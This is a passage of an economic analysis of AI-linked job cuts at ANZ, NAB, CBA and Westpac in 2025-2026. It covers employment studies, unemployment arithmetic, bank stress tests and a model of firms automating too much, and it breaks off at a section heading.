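CBA kept cutting jobs in 2026. In February it proposed to cut about 300, mostly in technology, according to The Nightly's *NAB cuts jobs in Australia as it increases overseas workforce*. About 120 more followed in April. By November The Queenslander expected the total to reach 1,000 by the end of the year. CBA's annual net profit at the time was nearly $11 billion, far more than NAB's, so falling profits are unlikely to explain the cuts.

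Matt Comyn, CBA's chief executive, has been blunter than his rivals about AI's effect on jobs. BeInCrypto's *CEO of Australia’s Largest Bank Sees AI Workforce Consequences Across the Economy* (2026) quotes his opinion article, where he wrote that at CBA, as at many large organisations, "some work will be done by smaller teams". He argued that employers should tell people this now: "Pretending otherwise does not protect workers. It only ensures they are surprised later." He expected some kinds of jobs to grow, and thought it much easier to see which tasks would disappear than to imagine the new jobs that might replace them.

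That last argument often comes up in debates about automation, and it is partly right, since some of today's jobs, such as app design, did not exist in the 1960s. But it is not evidence that enough new jobs will appear, or that a redundant bank employee could do them. The remark about smaller teams is more informative because it describes people using AI to do more, so that a team needs fewer of them. A bank can easily leave out such job losses if it counts only people whose whole job an AI system has taken over.

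Comyn has also called for regulation, but of a different kind from Matos's. Murdoch and Thomas (2026), in *CBA chief Matt Comyn says Australia must retain economic value of AI*, reported his speech to shareholders on 14 October, a month before Matos's remarks to parliament. Comyn said regulation had to keep pace with the technology and should build trust, make global technology companies follow Australian laws and standards, and keep more of the economic value of AI in Australia.

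Comyn was talking about laws that Australia could pass by itself, and about technology companies more than employers. The concern about economic value is still connected to jobs, because if a bank replaces Australian staff with an American company's AI system, some of the money it used to pay in wages goes overseas as fees. Rules that kept more of that money in Australia could help pay for retraining or support, but they would not by themselves slow the layoffs.

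### Westpac's 150,000 hours

Westpac estimates that five AI agents working in mortgages and consumer finance would remove 250,000 manual activities and free about 150,000 hours of staff time a year, Business Standard reported. About 100,000 of those hours would come from checking payslips and bank statements for home loans, and the rest from consumer finance. Andrew McMullan, the bank's chief data, digital and AI officer, told investors about the agents on 15 September 2026, the day of Matos's Sydney speech.

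A full-time employee works roughly 1,700 hours a year after holidays and other leave, so 150,000 hours is equivalent to about 88 full-time jobs. Assuming 1,600 or 1,800 hours a year would give 94 or 83.

The estimate is less certain. Westpac was presenting expected benefits to investors, and its figures imply that each manual activity takes an average of 36 minutes, which seems long for checking a payslip. Either an "activity" includes several steps, such as chasing a missing document, or the estimate is too high.

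Even if the figure is accurate, Westpac need not make 88 people redundant. If 2,000 employees shared the saving equally, each would gain 75 hours a year, or less than two hours a week, which they might use to answer customers faster or handle more loans. Westpac would have to reorganise the work before those small savings added up to whole jobs it could cut.

Westpac could do that without dismissing anyone. If a tenth of the 2,000 left each year, it would normally hire 200 replacements. Hiring only 112 would shrink the group by 88 within a year.

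AI can also create work that offsets some of the time it saves. CPA's *Finance workers* (2026), an article in the newspaper of the Communist Party of Australia, reports on the Finance Sector Union's interviews with workers in banking, insurance and pension funds. Most saw benefits in AI, but some said that it had given customers false information and that staff had to fix the errors. Nicole McPherson, the union's national assistant secretary, argued that when AI produces more than people can safely check, it "has not removed the work, it has intensified it". In-depth interviews can show that this happens but not how often. The union is also campaigning for tighter rules on AI. Still, if an AI agent saves ten minutes on a loan application but adds four minutes of checking, the net saving is only six minutes. It is unclear whether Westpac's estimate allows for such checking.

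In October, a month after the presentation, Westpac said it would cut 250 employees. The agents could account for at most about a third of those jobs, even if Westpac had turned every hour they saved into redundancies. The union said the bank had also cut more than 200 jobs early in the year.

### Adding up the four banks' cuts

The Queenslander's total of about 6,000 job cuts since September 2025 seems to leave out part of NAB's plan. The article lists 3,500 jobs at ANZ, 1,000 at CBA, 250 at Westpac and the first 1,500 at NAB, which add up to 6,250. With NAB's other 1,000, the total is 7,250. Smaller rounds of cuts covered in other reports would raise it further.

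| Bank | Main cuts, completed or planned | Other reported cuts |
|---|---|---|
| ANZ | 3,500 | 1,000 contractors |
| NAB | 2,500 | 410 and 447 |
| CBA | 1,000 | The rounds of 300 and 120 are probably part of the 1,000 |
| Westpac | 250 | More than 200 |
| Total | 7,250 | About 2,060 |

Together these come to about 9,300 jobs, but that includes 2,500 at NAB that had not gone by the time of the hearings. The union's estimate of more than 10,000 was for jobs that had already disappeared over two years, so the comparable total is about 6,800. The union would need more than 3,000 other losses to reach its figure. Some could date from the year before September 2025, which the press total does not cover, and some could be at smaller banks.

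The union may also count differently. When NAB cut 410 roles in 2025, the union said the change would affect 728 workers, iTnews' *NAB makes cuts to technology and enterprise operations division* reported. A worker can be affected without losing a job, for example by having to apply for a new position in the same team. If the larger estimate includes such workers, it measures disruption as well as job losses.

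Like ANZ's count, these totals leave out hiring, so they do not equal the fall in employment at the four banks. They are also not a measure of jobs lost to AI, although they are often quoted in stories about it. If NAB's 15 were the only AI-related redundancies among the 7,250, AI would account for 0.2% of the total. The true share is probably well above that, but the banks' public statements do not allow a much closer estimate.

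### Why the label on a job cut is unreliable

Banks have reasons both to exaggerate the role of AI and to play it down. A chief executive who blames AI can make a cut look modern and unavoidable, when the real cause may be falling profit or too much hiring in earlier years. Denying a link helps a bank's relations with politicians, unions and staff. Steel told the Joint AI committee that NAB's workforce was very willing to learn about AI but that some people might resist. They would have good reason to resist if the bank announced that hundreds of their colleagues had lost their jobs because of AI.

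CBA's retreat in August 2025 probably gave any Australian bank that was replacing people with AI a new reason to attribute the change to something else. It showed that a union could challenge a claim about AI with evidence from the people doing the work. ANZ announced its 3,500 job cuts less than three weeks later and attributed them to duplication. Its duplicated systems were real, and there is no sign that the events at CBA influenced its explanation.

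AI can also lead to job cuts before it can do any of the work, because a bank may cut staff to pay for it. Reuters' *Australia’s NAB to cut up to 2,500 jobs* (2026) reported that NAB's restructure was meant partly to fund growth and technology. International Business Times' *National Australia Bank Announces 2,500 Job Cuts in Workforce Simplification Push* (2026) reported that the bank would spend some of the savings on automation. A bank might, for example, close a team of policy analysts to pay for an AI system for its mortgage business. It could correctly say that AI had not replaced the analysts, although they would have kept their jobs if the bank had not wanted to buy the system. If the system works, it may also reduce the number of mortgage staff.

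Redundancy figures are especially likely to miss young people looking for their first job. Comyn wrote that some careers at CBA would "steepen" as people used AI to take on complex work sooner, which could be good for the juniors it hires. But banks have traditionally hired juniors to do routine work and trained them through it, so a bank may want fewer of them if AI does more of that work. This is not yet happening at NAB, which plans to increase its intake of about 180 graduates. If NAB halved the intake instead, 90 people would miss out on a job, six times the number of redundancies it links to AI, and the number of redundancies would not change.

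## Whether AI could remove half of jobs

In public discussions of AI, people use the same fraction, half, for three different outcomes. A bank that stopped hiring graduates could lose half of its junior jobs in a few years without making anyone redundant. A country's employers could lay off half of their workers over five years while most of those people found other jobs. The third outcome is half of all workers being unemployed at once.

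### Half of which jobs?

The best-known forecast that AI could eliminate half of a class of jobs came from Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic makes the Claude models. In May 2025 he predicted that half of entry-level white-collar jobs might disappear within one to five years, with unemployment rising to between 10% and 20%, as Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*. American layoffs were unusually low in May 2026, the earliest date in his range, but the range runs until May 2030, so the forecast could still come true.

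Amodei has since cited the Jevons paradox as a reason jobs might survive. The paradox is named after a nineteenth-century economist who observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal, because people found many new uses for cheaper steam power. If AI automates 90% of a job, Amodei argued, "everyone does the 10% of the job".

Matos may well have known of Amodei's forecast, since he had pointed to AI developers' warnings in September. But 凤凰网 gave no source for Matos's 50% figure, which, unlike Amodei's forecast, was not limited to junior office workers.

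Half of entry-level office jobs is far fewer than half of all jobs. In a sample of American payrolls covering millions of workers, people aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in November 2022, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*. If half of their jobs disappeared, office jobs or not, total employment in the sample would fall by less than 4%. Some entry-level workers are older than 25, so the true figure could be higher, but it would still be far below 50%. Amodei himself forecast unemployment of at most 20% alongside the loss of half of entry-level office jobs.

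Half of ANZ's staff would be a smaller loss still, about 20,000 people in a country where more than 14 million have jobs. Some companies are already cutting a large share of their staff. 凤凰网 reported Matos's remark alongside a reorganisation at the Australian design software company Canva, in which 22% of staff were leaving, and Microsoft's offer of buyouts to a quarter of its roughly 223,000 employees. Some employees may decline a buyout, and a company can also shrink because it is losing customers to a rival that is hiring.

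### Exposure, displacement and reabsorption

Estimates of AI's effect on work usually start from exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Researchers go through a list of each occupation's tasks and judge whether a language model would save significant time on each one. They can use high scores to identify where jobs might be lost, but the scores don't predict that they will be. Teachers, for example, have many exposed tasks, such as writing lesson plans, but schools still need an adult in the classroom.

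Displacement is the loss of a job because a machine or program now does the work. The amount of displacement that results from exposure to AI depends on how much demand for the product grows when it gets cheaper. If AI takes over half the working time in a job at almost no cost, each employee can produce twice as much. The employer then needs half the staff if demand stays the same, three quarters if lower prices raise demand by 50% (1.5 ÷ 2), and all of them if demand doubles.

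In radiology, demand seems to have kept up. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, researchers from the Budget Lab at Yale pointed out that AI can already outperform doctors at this work, yet radiologists are busier and better paid than ever.

The same arithmetic shows a weakness in Amodei's later argument. If AI does 90% of a job, each worker can produce ten times as much, so keeping everyone employed requires customers to buy ten times as much. That might happen with software, which has many possible uses that nobody has yet paid to develop. But a bank whose staff could each process ten times as many home loans would not find ten times as many borrowers.

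Whether a given number of layoffs becomes a crisis depends largely on reabsorption, the movement of displaced workers into new jobs with the same employer or another one.

### Why laying off half does not mean half unemployed

Economists describe unemployment with two flows. Let s be the share of workers who lose their jobs each month, f the share of unemployed people who find one each month, and u the unemployment rate, meaning the unemployed as a share of everyone who is working or looking for work. Each month s(1 − u) of this labour force becomes unemployed, and fu finds work. Unemployment stops changing when the two are equal:

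s(1 − u) = fu, and therefore u = s / (s + f)

| Workers losing jobs each month (s) | Unemployed people finding jobs each month (f) | Unemployment rate (u) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 4.8% |
| 2% | 20% | 9.1% |
| 2% | 10% | 16.7% |

Doubling the rate of job loss nearly doubles unemployment. Halving the rate at which people find work nearly doubles it again, because the average search then lasts ten months instead of five. Unemployment would reach 20%, Amodei's upper figure, if the job-loss rate were 2% and the job-finding rate were 8%.

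For half the labour force to be unemployed at once, the share of workers losing their jobs each month would have to equal the share of unemployed people finding work. If 20% of unemployed people still found work each month, employers would have to dismiss a fifth of their workers every month. If employers dismissed 2% a month, the average job search would have to last fifty months.

Ordinary layoffs show how much the two meanings of "half" differ. American employers laid off 1.6 million people in September 2026, or 1% of their payrolls, according to Labor Department figures that Lichtenberg reported. At that rate, layoffs add up to half of all payroll jobs in a little over four years. This doesn't cause a crisis because some people are laid off more than once and most find another job.

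If AI led employers to lay off half of the workforce over five years, in addition to the usual 1% a month, the monthly layoff rate would rise to about 1.8%. Unemployment would settle at roughly 8.4% if 20% of the unemployed still found work each month, and at about 15.5% if only 10% did. If the extra layoffs all came within one year, unemployment would be about 21% and 34%, respectively. Matos gave no period for his 50%, and the unemployment rate depends heavily on it.

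The formula treats s and f as independent, which is an important weakness here. When AI removes a job for good and no other opening replaces it, more people compete for the remaining vacancies, and f falls. If half of all jobs disappeared and no new ones appeared, f would keep falling until half the labour force was out of work, however slowly the layoffs came. The unemployment rate also leaves out people who stop looking for work, so it could understate the damage if many older workers gave up.

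### How quickly displaced workers find new jobs

Early evidence suggests that people who lose jobs in occupations exposed to AI are now taking longer to find new work, but not drastically longer. Pierfrancesco Mei, an economist at Goldman Sachs, studied Americans who had lost such jobs since 2025. They took about a month longer to find work than other people who lost jobs, and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*. The delay in returning to full-time work was about five weeks for those aged 35 and over, and three weeks for younger people.

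A month's delay matters to a family without a salary, but it would not by itself produce mass unemployment. If the average search rose from five months to six for everyone, f would fall from 20% to about 16.7%. With s at 2%, unemployment would rise from 9.1% to 10.7%. However, the people Mei studied were looking for work when few others had lost similar jobs, and a large wave of layoffs would make their search harder. Although they worked in exposed occupations, some may have lost their jobs because of offshoring or a fall in sales rather than AI.

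People who lose a job and find another can still end up worse off. A government survey covered Americans who lost jobs for any reason between 2023 and 2025 after at least three years with the same employer. By January 2026, 72.9% of those aged 25 to 54 were working again, compared with 57.3% of those aged 55 to 64. Of all those surveyed who had lost full-time jobs and found new ones, about 49% earned at least as much as before, down from about 62% in the previous survey.

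Mei's earlier research, on data going back to 1979, found that the real earnings of people who lost jobs to technology grew more slowly for years afterwards than those of people who lost jobs for other reasons. Earnings losses over ten years were about half as large for people who were young, had degrees or lived in cities. Many bank employees fit that description, but older employees who live in country towns and have no degree do not.

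### What the employment studies have found

The clearest sign of harm so far is among young Americans in occupations exposed to AI. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used anonymous payroll records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms, to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms employed between 3.5 and 5 million people. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by exposure and compared employment across the groups for workers of the same age.

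Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and rose by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as it did in the other jobs (1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10). In data up to July 2025, this shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

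The loss came from reduced hiring. Young people already in exposed jobs did not leave or lose them more often than before, as they would have if employers were replacing existing staff. A count of redundancies at the Australian banks would not show this kind of loss. The lab's dashboard, updated in October 2026, shows a similar split among software developers and customer service representatives, two occupations that matter to banks. In both, employment has dropped noticeably for the youngest workers and grown for the oldest.

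The declines were also concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to AI, while employment was flat or rising in those where people mainly use it as an aid. This is some of the best evidence that AI is involved, because higher interest rates or the end of the pandemic hiring boom would not obviously divide occupations this way.

This still doesn't prove that AI is the cause. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations shrank from about 18 percentage points to 9, and the smaller estimate was hard to distinguish from zero. Perhaps the market for graduates weakened for other reasons. But AI is particularly good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, so adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's real effect. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson,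 Chandar and Chen, 2026), a summary of the same research, acknowledges that some of the differences began before ChatGPT and that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

They found no widespread job losses across workers of all ages. Employment in their sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed occupations. Later figures suggest that growth in exposed jobs has nearly stopped. Richardson reported in *Canaries Dashboard* that employment in highly exposed occupations grew 0.1% in the year to July 2026, compared with 1.1% in the least exposed.

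The Budget Lab at Yale looked for a much larger effect by tracking the mix of occupations across the American labour market for the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. It found that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had barely changed, and that unemployed people were not increasingly likely to come from exposed jobs. The mix of occupations had been changing slightly faster than when computers and the internet arrived, but the faster change had begun before ChatGPT's release. The lab's update of 14 October 2026 still found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

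The Yale and Stanford results can be reconciled. Workers aged 22 to 25 held about 7% of jobs in the Stanford sample, and a little over half of them worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations. A 19% shortfall in that group amounts to less than 1% of all employment. The Yale researchers wrote that their method could miss a small effect but would detect a large one, and the Stanford shortfall is about the size it could miss.

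In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard could check which Danish employers and workers were using AI, which the American studies could not do. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked the answers to official records of pay, hours and employment. The survey covered 11 occupations exposed to AI, including financial advisers, customer support staff, office clerks and software developers.

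Humlum and Vestergaard compared changes in pay and hours among people who used chatbots with changes among similar people who did not. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they found effects close to zero and could rule out an average effect larger than 2%. Of the users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Employment changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged AI than at other workplaces, even for young staff.

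Denmark also had a decline in young workers' employment in exposed occupations, but employers that had adopted chatbots were not responsible for it. This seriously weakens the simplest reading of the Stanford study, that firms buy AI and then hire fewer juniors. AI could still have contributed in a way the comparison would miss. For example, if an advertising agency's clients start writing their own copy with a chatbot, the agency may hire fewer juniors even if it doesn't use AI itself. The records also end in December 2024, when chatbots mostly answered questions and were much less able to carry out long tasks on their own.

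Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the US government's monthly household survey to see whether unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 jumped in the summer of 2026. They chose June to August because new graduates enter the labour market then, and their unemployment rate is usually nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. They found no jump compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking raised the rate by almost two percentage points but did not change these findings.

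This does not contradict the Stanford finding, because a graduate who cannot get a software job and works in a shop instead has lost a good start to a career but does not count as unemployed.

The American studies probably detect some effect of AI on young people's hiring, though its size is uncertain. If the Stanford shortfall kept growing by about four percentage points a year, it would reach 50% around 2033, three years after Amodei's forecast ends. But a linear projection is unreliable when the technology is improving this quickly. The studies are also only indirect evidence for Australia, where employers can buy the same AI systems but may hire or offshore differently in response.

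### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that American companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That is about 5,000 a month, or 0.3% of the roughly 1.6 million American layoffs in a typical month. The count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. Using a model meant to include such effects, Goldman estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June 2026.

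Another count, by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, has varied far more than changes in the technology could explain. Employers cited AI for 38,579 planned job cuts in May 2026, about 40% of that month's total, and for only 1,265 in October. A few large companies' announcements may have raised the May figure, or employers may have since stopped finding AI a useful explanation for cuts. The Australian banks' counts of AI redundancies are unreliable for similar reasons.

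The same Goldman economists estimated that construction linked to data centres had added 319,000 jobs since 2022, relative to the industry's normal trend. The difference between this figure and the layoff count does not show that AI has created 111,000 jobs. The layoff count is too low, the construction work ends when the buildings are finished, and someone who has spent ten years checking mortgage documents cannot easily become an electrician.

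The wider American labour market was weak in late 2026, mainly because employers were hiring slowly. They hired 5.4 million people in September, 3.4% of payrolls. In early November, the four-week average of new weekly claims for unemployment benefits was 195,000, the lowest on record. But payrolls then fell by 6,000 in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000. That is one month's figure, and the government may revise it. The fall would fit an economy in which employers keep their existing staff but hire few new people, the pattern the Stanford study found for young people in exposed jobs.

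### Forecasts well below one half

Goldman's forecast for the coming years is much larger than the losses so far but much smaller than 50%. Its economist Joseph Briggs estimated in October 2026 that AI could displace up to 9% of workers as it spreads, and that slower hiring could reduce employment by another 3% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). The consultancy McKinsey has projected that 6 million to 16 million American workers may need to change occupation by 2035. The middle of that range is about 7% of employees.

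Neither figure forecasts unemployment. In June Briggs had said the 9%, about 15 million workers over a decade, would be "reallocated to new positions". If employers spread those layoffs evenly over ten years, s would rise from 1% to less than 1.1% a month. With f at 20%, unemployment would rise from 4.8% to about 5.1%, which many people might not notice.

Briggs expects the job losses to come unevenly over time. He found that the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, held steady when the economy was growing, fell in recessions and did not recover afterwards. Companies seem to put off unpleasant reorganisations until falling sales force them to act. If all of the 9% lost their jobs in one year of recession, s would rise to 1.75%. If f also fell to 15%, unemployment would settle at about 10.4%, within Amodei's range, although AI would have displaced fewer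 than one worker in ten.

Goldman's 9% estimate assumes that AI will eventually raise productivity by 15%. Briggs and a colleague assumed the same gain in August 2025, when they put displacement at 6% to 7%, so his estimate has risen even though the assumed productivity gain hasn't. If displacement grew in proportion to productivity, a crude assumption, displacing half of all workers would take a productivity gain of about 83%. Someone who expects AI to do most office work within a few years will therefore find 9% much too low, largely because they disagree with Goldman about the technology rather than the labour market.

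### Why past data may miss a stronger system

AI's ability to complete whole paid projects has grown much faster than any of these employment effects. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

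A simple calculation suggests why the low score might have had no effect on jobs while the higher one could have a large one. Suppose a project takes a person 100 hours, and checking an AI agent's attempt takes 10. If the attempt fails, the person does the whole project by hand. At a success rate of 2.5%, the expected time is 107.5 hours (10 for checking plus 97.5% of 100), so an employer would lose time by using the agent. At 41.3%, it falls to 68.7 hours, almost a third less than doing the project by hand. At 90%, it would be 20 hours.

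Employment figures from the period when AI wasted time could therefore be almost useless for predicting what happens once it saves time. None of the employment studies covers a month in which employers could use Claude Fable 5.2. The Danish records end almost two years before its release, and the Stanford payroll records end five months before. The studies are good evidence against the claim that AI had removed a large share of jobs by mid-2026, but weak evidence about employment in 2028.

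The data may also miss some early losses. Freelancers are not on a company's payroll, so a designer who gets half as many commissions does not appear in ADP's records or in a count of layoffs. If companies start by using AI for the kind of freelance work the index tests, the first effects will be hard to see.

### Why a capable AI may not replace its users

The 41.3% score measures AI's success on freelance projects, not the share of jobs it can do. A freelance project comes with a brief and ends when the client has the finished work. An employee also has to work out what needs doing, remember why the last attempt failed, deal with angry customers and take responsibility for mistakes. If a bank cannot tell in advance which 59% of attempts will fail, it still needs people who know the work well enough to check it.

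The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan compares such work to a sandwich whose bun grows as the meat shrinks, with people doing less of the central task and more supervision and checking. This probably describes many office jobs in 2026. The comparison would be less convincing if AI systems also became good at checking each other's work, since employers could then automate some of the supervision and checking too.

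Employers are also slow to adopt AI. A quarter of American workplaces used it in late 2026, according to the Census Bureau figures in Goldman's tracker, although the share was above 60% in computing and publishing. A bank has to connect a new system to old software, protect its customers' data and satisfy its regulator before it can let an AI agent make loan decisions. These delays can protect a job for years, but not permanently.

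In a November 2026 essay, the political writer Richard Hanania listed eight motives for a manager to keep staff whose reports AI could write, including having people to boss around, having "someone to share blame with" and not wanting to feel like a bad person. He may be partly joking, but managers' status often does depend on how many people they manage. Such motives weaken when a company is losing money, which fits Briggs's finding that automation speeds up in recessions.

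### What losing half of all jobs would take

In the Stanford lab's payroll sample, the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI, out of five, accounted for 66% of employment in November 2022. To eliminate half of all jobs from those two groups alone, AI would have to remove about three quarters of their jobs, and the people affected would have to find no new work. Exposed jobs make up a larger share of the sample than of the American economy, so the proportion needed nationally would be even higher. Otherwise, automation would have to spread to nursing, building, cleaning and other physical work, which would require capable robots as well as better language models.

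AI could remove half of entry-level office jobs much more easily than half of all jobs. Employers can get there by not replacing juniors who leave or are promoted, and the Stanford data suggest that American employers have already gone part of the way. It could plausibly happen within several years if AI keeps improving at its recent pace. Some companies, especially those that sell routine writing, coding or customer support, could lose half their staff sooner.

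AI could in principle eliminate half of all jobs, but nothing in the employment data up to late 2026 points to this. AI would have to eliminate jobs faster than new demand and new kinds of work create them. A country could be in serious trouble long before it lost half its jobs. The formula gives an unemployment rate of 16.7% if employers lay off 2% of workers a month instead of 1% and the average job search takes ten months instead of five.

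## How mass layoffs could become a global crisis

An unemployment rate of 16.7% would be far above the 10% to 11% that regulators in Australia and New Zealand have assumed when testing whether banks could survive a deep recession. Trouble at a bank can turn mass layoffs into a longer slump. People who lose their wages spend less, and some stop paying their mortgages. Forced sales push down house prices, banks lose money and lend less, and firms short of customers and credit lay off more people.

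### From a lost salary to a bank loss

Suppose a couple owe $500,000 on a home worth $800,000, and one of them loses a well-paid office job. They cancel a holiday and eat out less, so other businesses lose sales within weeks. Friends who still have jobs may start saving more, in case they are next. The bank may not notice for months, because the couple can make repayments from savings. If the savings run out, they can sell the house and repay the loan. The bank loses money only if they can't pay and the house is worth less than the debt. If prices had fallen by 40%, the house would fetch $480,000, leaving the bank at least $20,000 short.

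Mass layoffs tend to cause both problems at once. A bank normally relies on its borrowers getting into trouble at different times and for unrelated reasons, such as illness or divorce, while other people are still buying houses. When many borrowers lose their jobs together, more of them have to sell and fewer people can buy. A bank with much of its money in home loans therefore depends heavily on other companies keeping their staff, which gives Matos a commercial reason to worry about their layoffs.

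When a bank loses money, its lending can fall by much more than the loss. Suppose a bank funds $100 of loans with $95 from depositors and bondholders and $5 from shareholders, and must keep shareholders' money at 5% or more of its loans. If it loses $1 on those loans, it has $4 of shareholders' money left, which can support only $80 of loans. Unless it replaces the lost $1 with new capital or profits, it must cut its lending from $99 to $80. Homebuyers can then borrow less, so house prices fall further, and a shop that needed credit to get through a bad year may close.

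Home loans need not be the main source of losses. When New Zealand's central bank tested the country's five biggest banks, including ANZ, against a deep recession, mortgages made up a third of credit losses, according to the public broadcaster RNZ (2025). Those losses came from people who had lost their jobs and could not pay. The rest came from other kinds of lending, presumably including loans to businesses whose customers had stopped spending.

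Australian households had both large debts and large savings in late 2026. Home prices had fallen by about 6% since March. Household debt was around 180% of disposable income, which the prudential regulator, APRA, warned "could amplify a more severe downturn" (Martin, 2026, *APRA flags household debt risk as housing market weakens*). APRA was especially concerned about a sharper fall in prices combined with a large rise in unemployment, which mass layoffs would probably bring.

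The savings would let borrowers keep up repayments for a time. The typical borrower could meet more than a year of repayments from money set aside in mortgage accounts, according to a Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA) estimate reported in Martin's *Reserve Bank says most mortgage holders can weather price falls* (2026). Only about 2% of owner-occupiers with variable-rate loans had too little income to cover repayments and essentials. Most owners also had a good deal of equity. If prices fell by another 20%, only about 5% of mortgages would exceed the value of the home, according to The Queenslander's *‘Contained’: home price plunge no big stability risk* (2026).

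### How severe the stress tests are

In a stress test, a regulator describes a hypothetical recession and works out, usually with the banks, how much money they would lose.

| Test | Unemployment | Fall in output | Fall in house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| APRA, reported in 2023 | 11% | 4% | 43% |
| APRA, 2024 | 10% | 4% | 40% |
| New Zealand, 2025 | 10.5% | 6.5% | 35% |

APRA concluded from the first of these that Australia's largest banks would withstand the crisis (Kadib, 2023, *Systemic banks survive APRA stress test*). New Zealand's central bank also considered its major banks well placed, although they would need years to rebuild their capital.

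The 2024 scenario best shows what would happen to borrowers. According to the RBA's *Resilience of Australian Households and Businesses* (2025), fewer than 4% of borrowers would be at severe risk of falling behind, and most of those could still sell their homes and repay in full, so fewer than 2% of borrowers might cost their bank money. If the bank lost a quarter of each of those loans, it would lose at most 0.5% of its home lending, or a tenth of the shareholders' money in the example above.

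Layoffs of 50% could be worse or milder than these tests, depending on how fast they came and how quickly people found new work. If they were spread over five years, the formula used earlier for American flows would give an unemployment rate of 8.4% to 15.5%, the lower end of which is below the rate in any of the three tests. If they all came in one year, the rate would be 21% to 34%, two to three times what the regulators assumed. Goldman's estimate that AI could displace 9% of workers gave a rate of 10.4% if all the losses fell in a single recession year, almost exactly the rate the regulators chose.

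If half the labour force were out of work at once, the tests would be of little use. Suppose the share of borrowers at severe risk rose only in proportion to unemployment, from 4% to 20%. If none of them could sell their homes for enough to repay their loans, and the bank lost a quarter of each loan, it would lose 5% of its home lending, which is all the shareholders' money in the example. The real losses would probably be larger, because savings would run out and few people could buy a house at any price.

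Even at 10% unemployment, layoffs caused by AI might do more damage than the tests suggest. The RBA is confident partly because people with mortgages tend to suffer less than others when the labour market weakens, so the vast majority would keep their jobs. But the jobs most exposed to AI include software development and financial advice, which often pay enough to get a mortgage. Workers who lose these jobs might also run out of savings before they find work that pays as well.

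So far the losses seem to have fallen mainly on young people looking for work. Sarah Hunter, an RBA official, saw early signs of this pattern across advanced economies, according to MacroBusiness' *Is the RBA worried about AI and jobs* (2026). These losses matter less to mortgage lenders because young people who cannot find a first job seldom have a mortgage to default on, although fewer first-time buyers would eventually push down house prices.

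The regulator APRA (2026) also jointly tested the four major banks and six large superannuation funds, which manage Australians' retirement savings, to see how trouble could spread between them. All ten withstood the test, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *APRA publishes findings of inaugural system risk stress test* (2026). The result is reassuring about sudden shocks in financial markets, but it gives little indication of how the institutions would cope with years of high unemployment.

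The RBA's published concerns about AI overlap only partly with Matos's. Xinhua's *Australia's central bank warns AI boom carries financial stability risks* (2026) describes cheaper cyber-attacks on banks, which Matos has also warned about, and the growing debts of companies building AI infrastructure. Lenders could lose money on those debts if AI earned less than investors expected. AI that worked very well could reduce that risk, but it would make mass layoffs more likely.

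### Why firms might automate too much

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why companies might continue layoffs even if mass layoffs would ruin their customers. Its argument rests on a demand externality, meaning that one firm's layoffs reduce other firms' sales and the firm making the layoffs does not bear those losses.

In a simple example, ten identical firms can each save 10 by replacing a group of workers with AI. Each group replaced then spends 30 less, spread equally across the ten firms, so each firm loses sales worth 3. A firm that automates alone saves 10 and loses 3, leaving it 7 better off, while the other nine lose 27 between them. If all ten automate, each saves 10 but loses 30, leaving it 20 worse off.

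| Firms that automate | Result for each of them | Result for each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +7 | −3 |
| 5 | −5 | −15 |
| 9 | −17 | −27 |
| 10 | −20 | – |

Whatever the others do, a firm does better by automating. If the other nine hold back, it gains 7 by automating and nothing by holding back. If they have automated, it loses 20 by automating too and 27 by not automating. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Better forecasts would not help, because every manager could foresee the loss of 20 and would still automate.

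Some executives already expect their rivals to make similar cuts. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. A competitor who believed him and feared that mass layoffs would hurt sales would have no reason to keep its own staff, because other companies' layoffs would reduce its sales anyway.

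### The model behind the example

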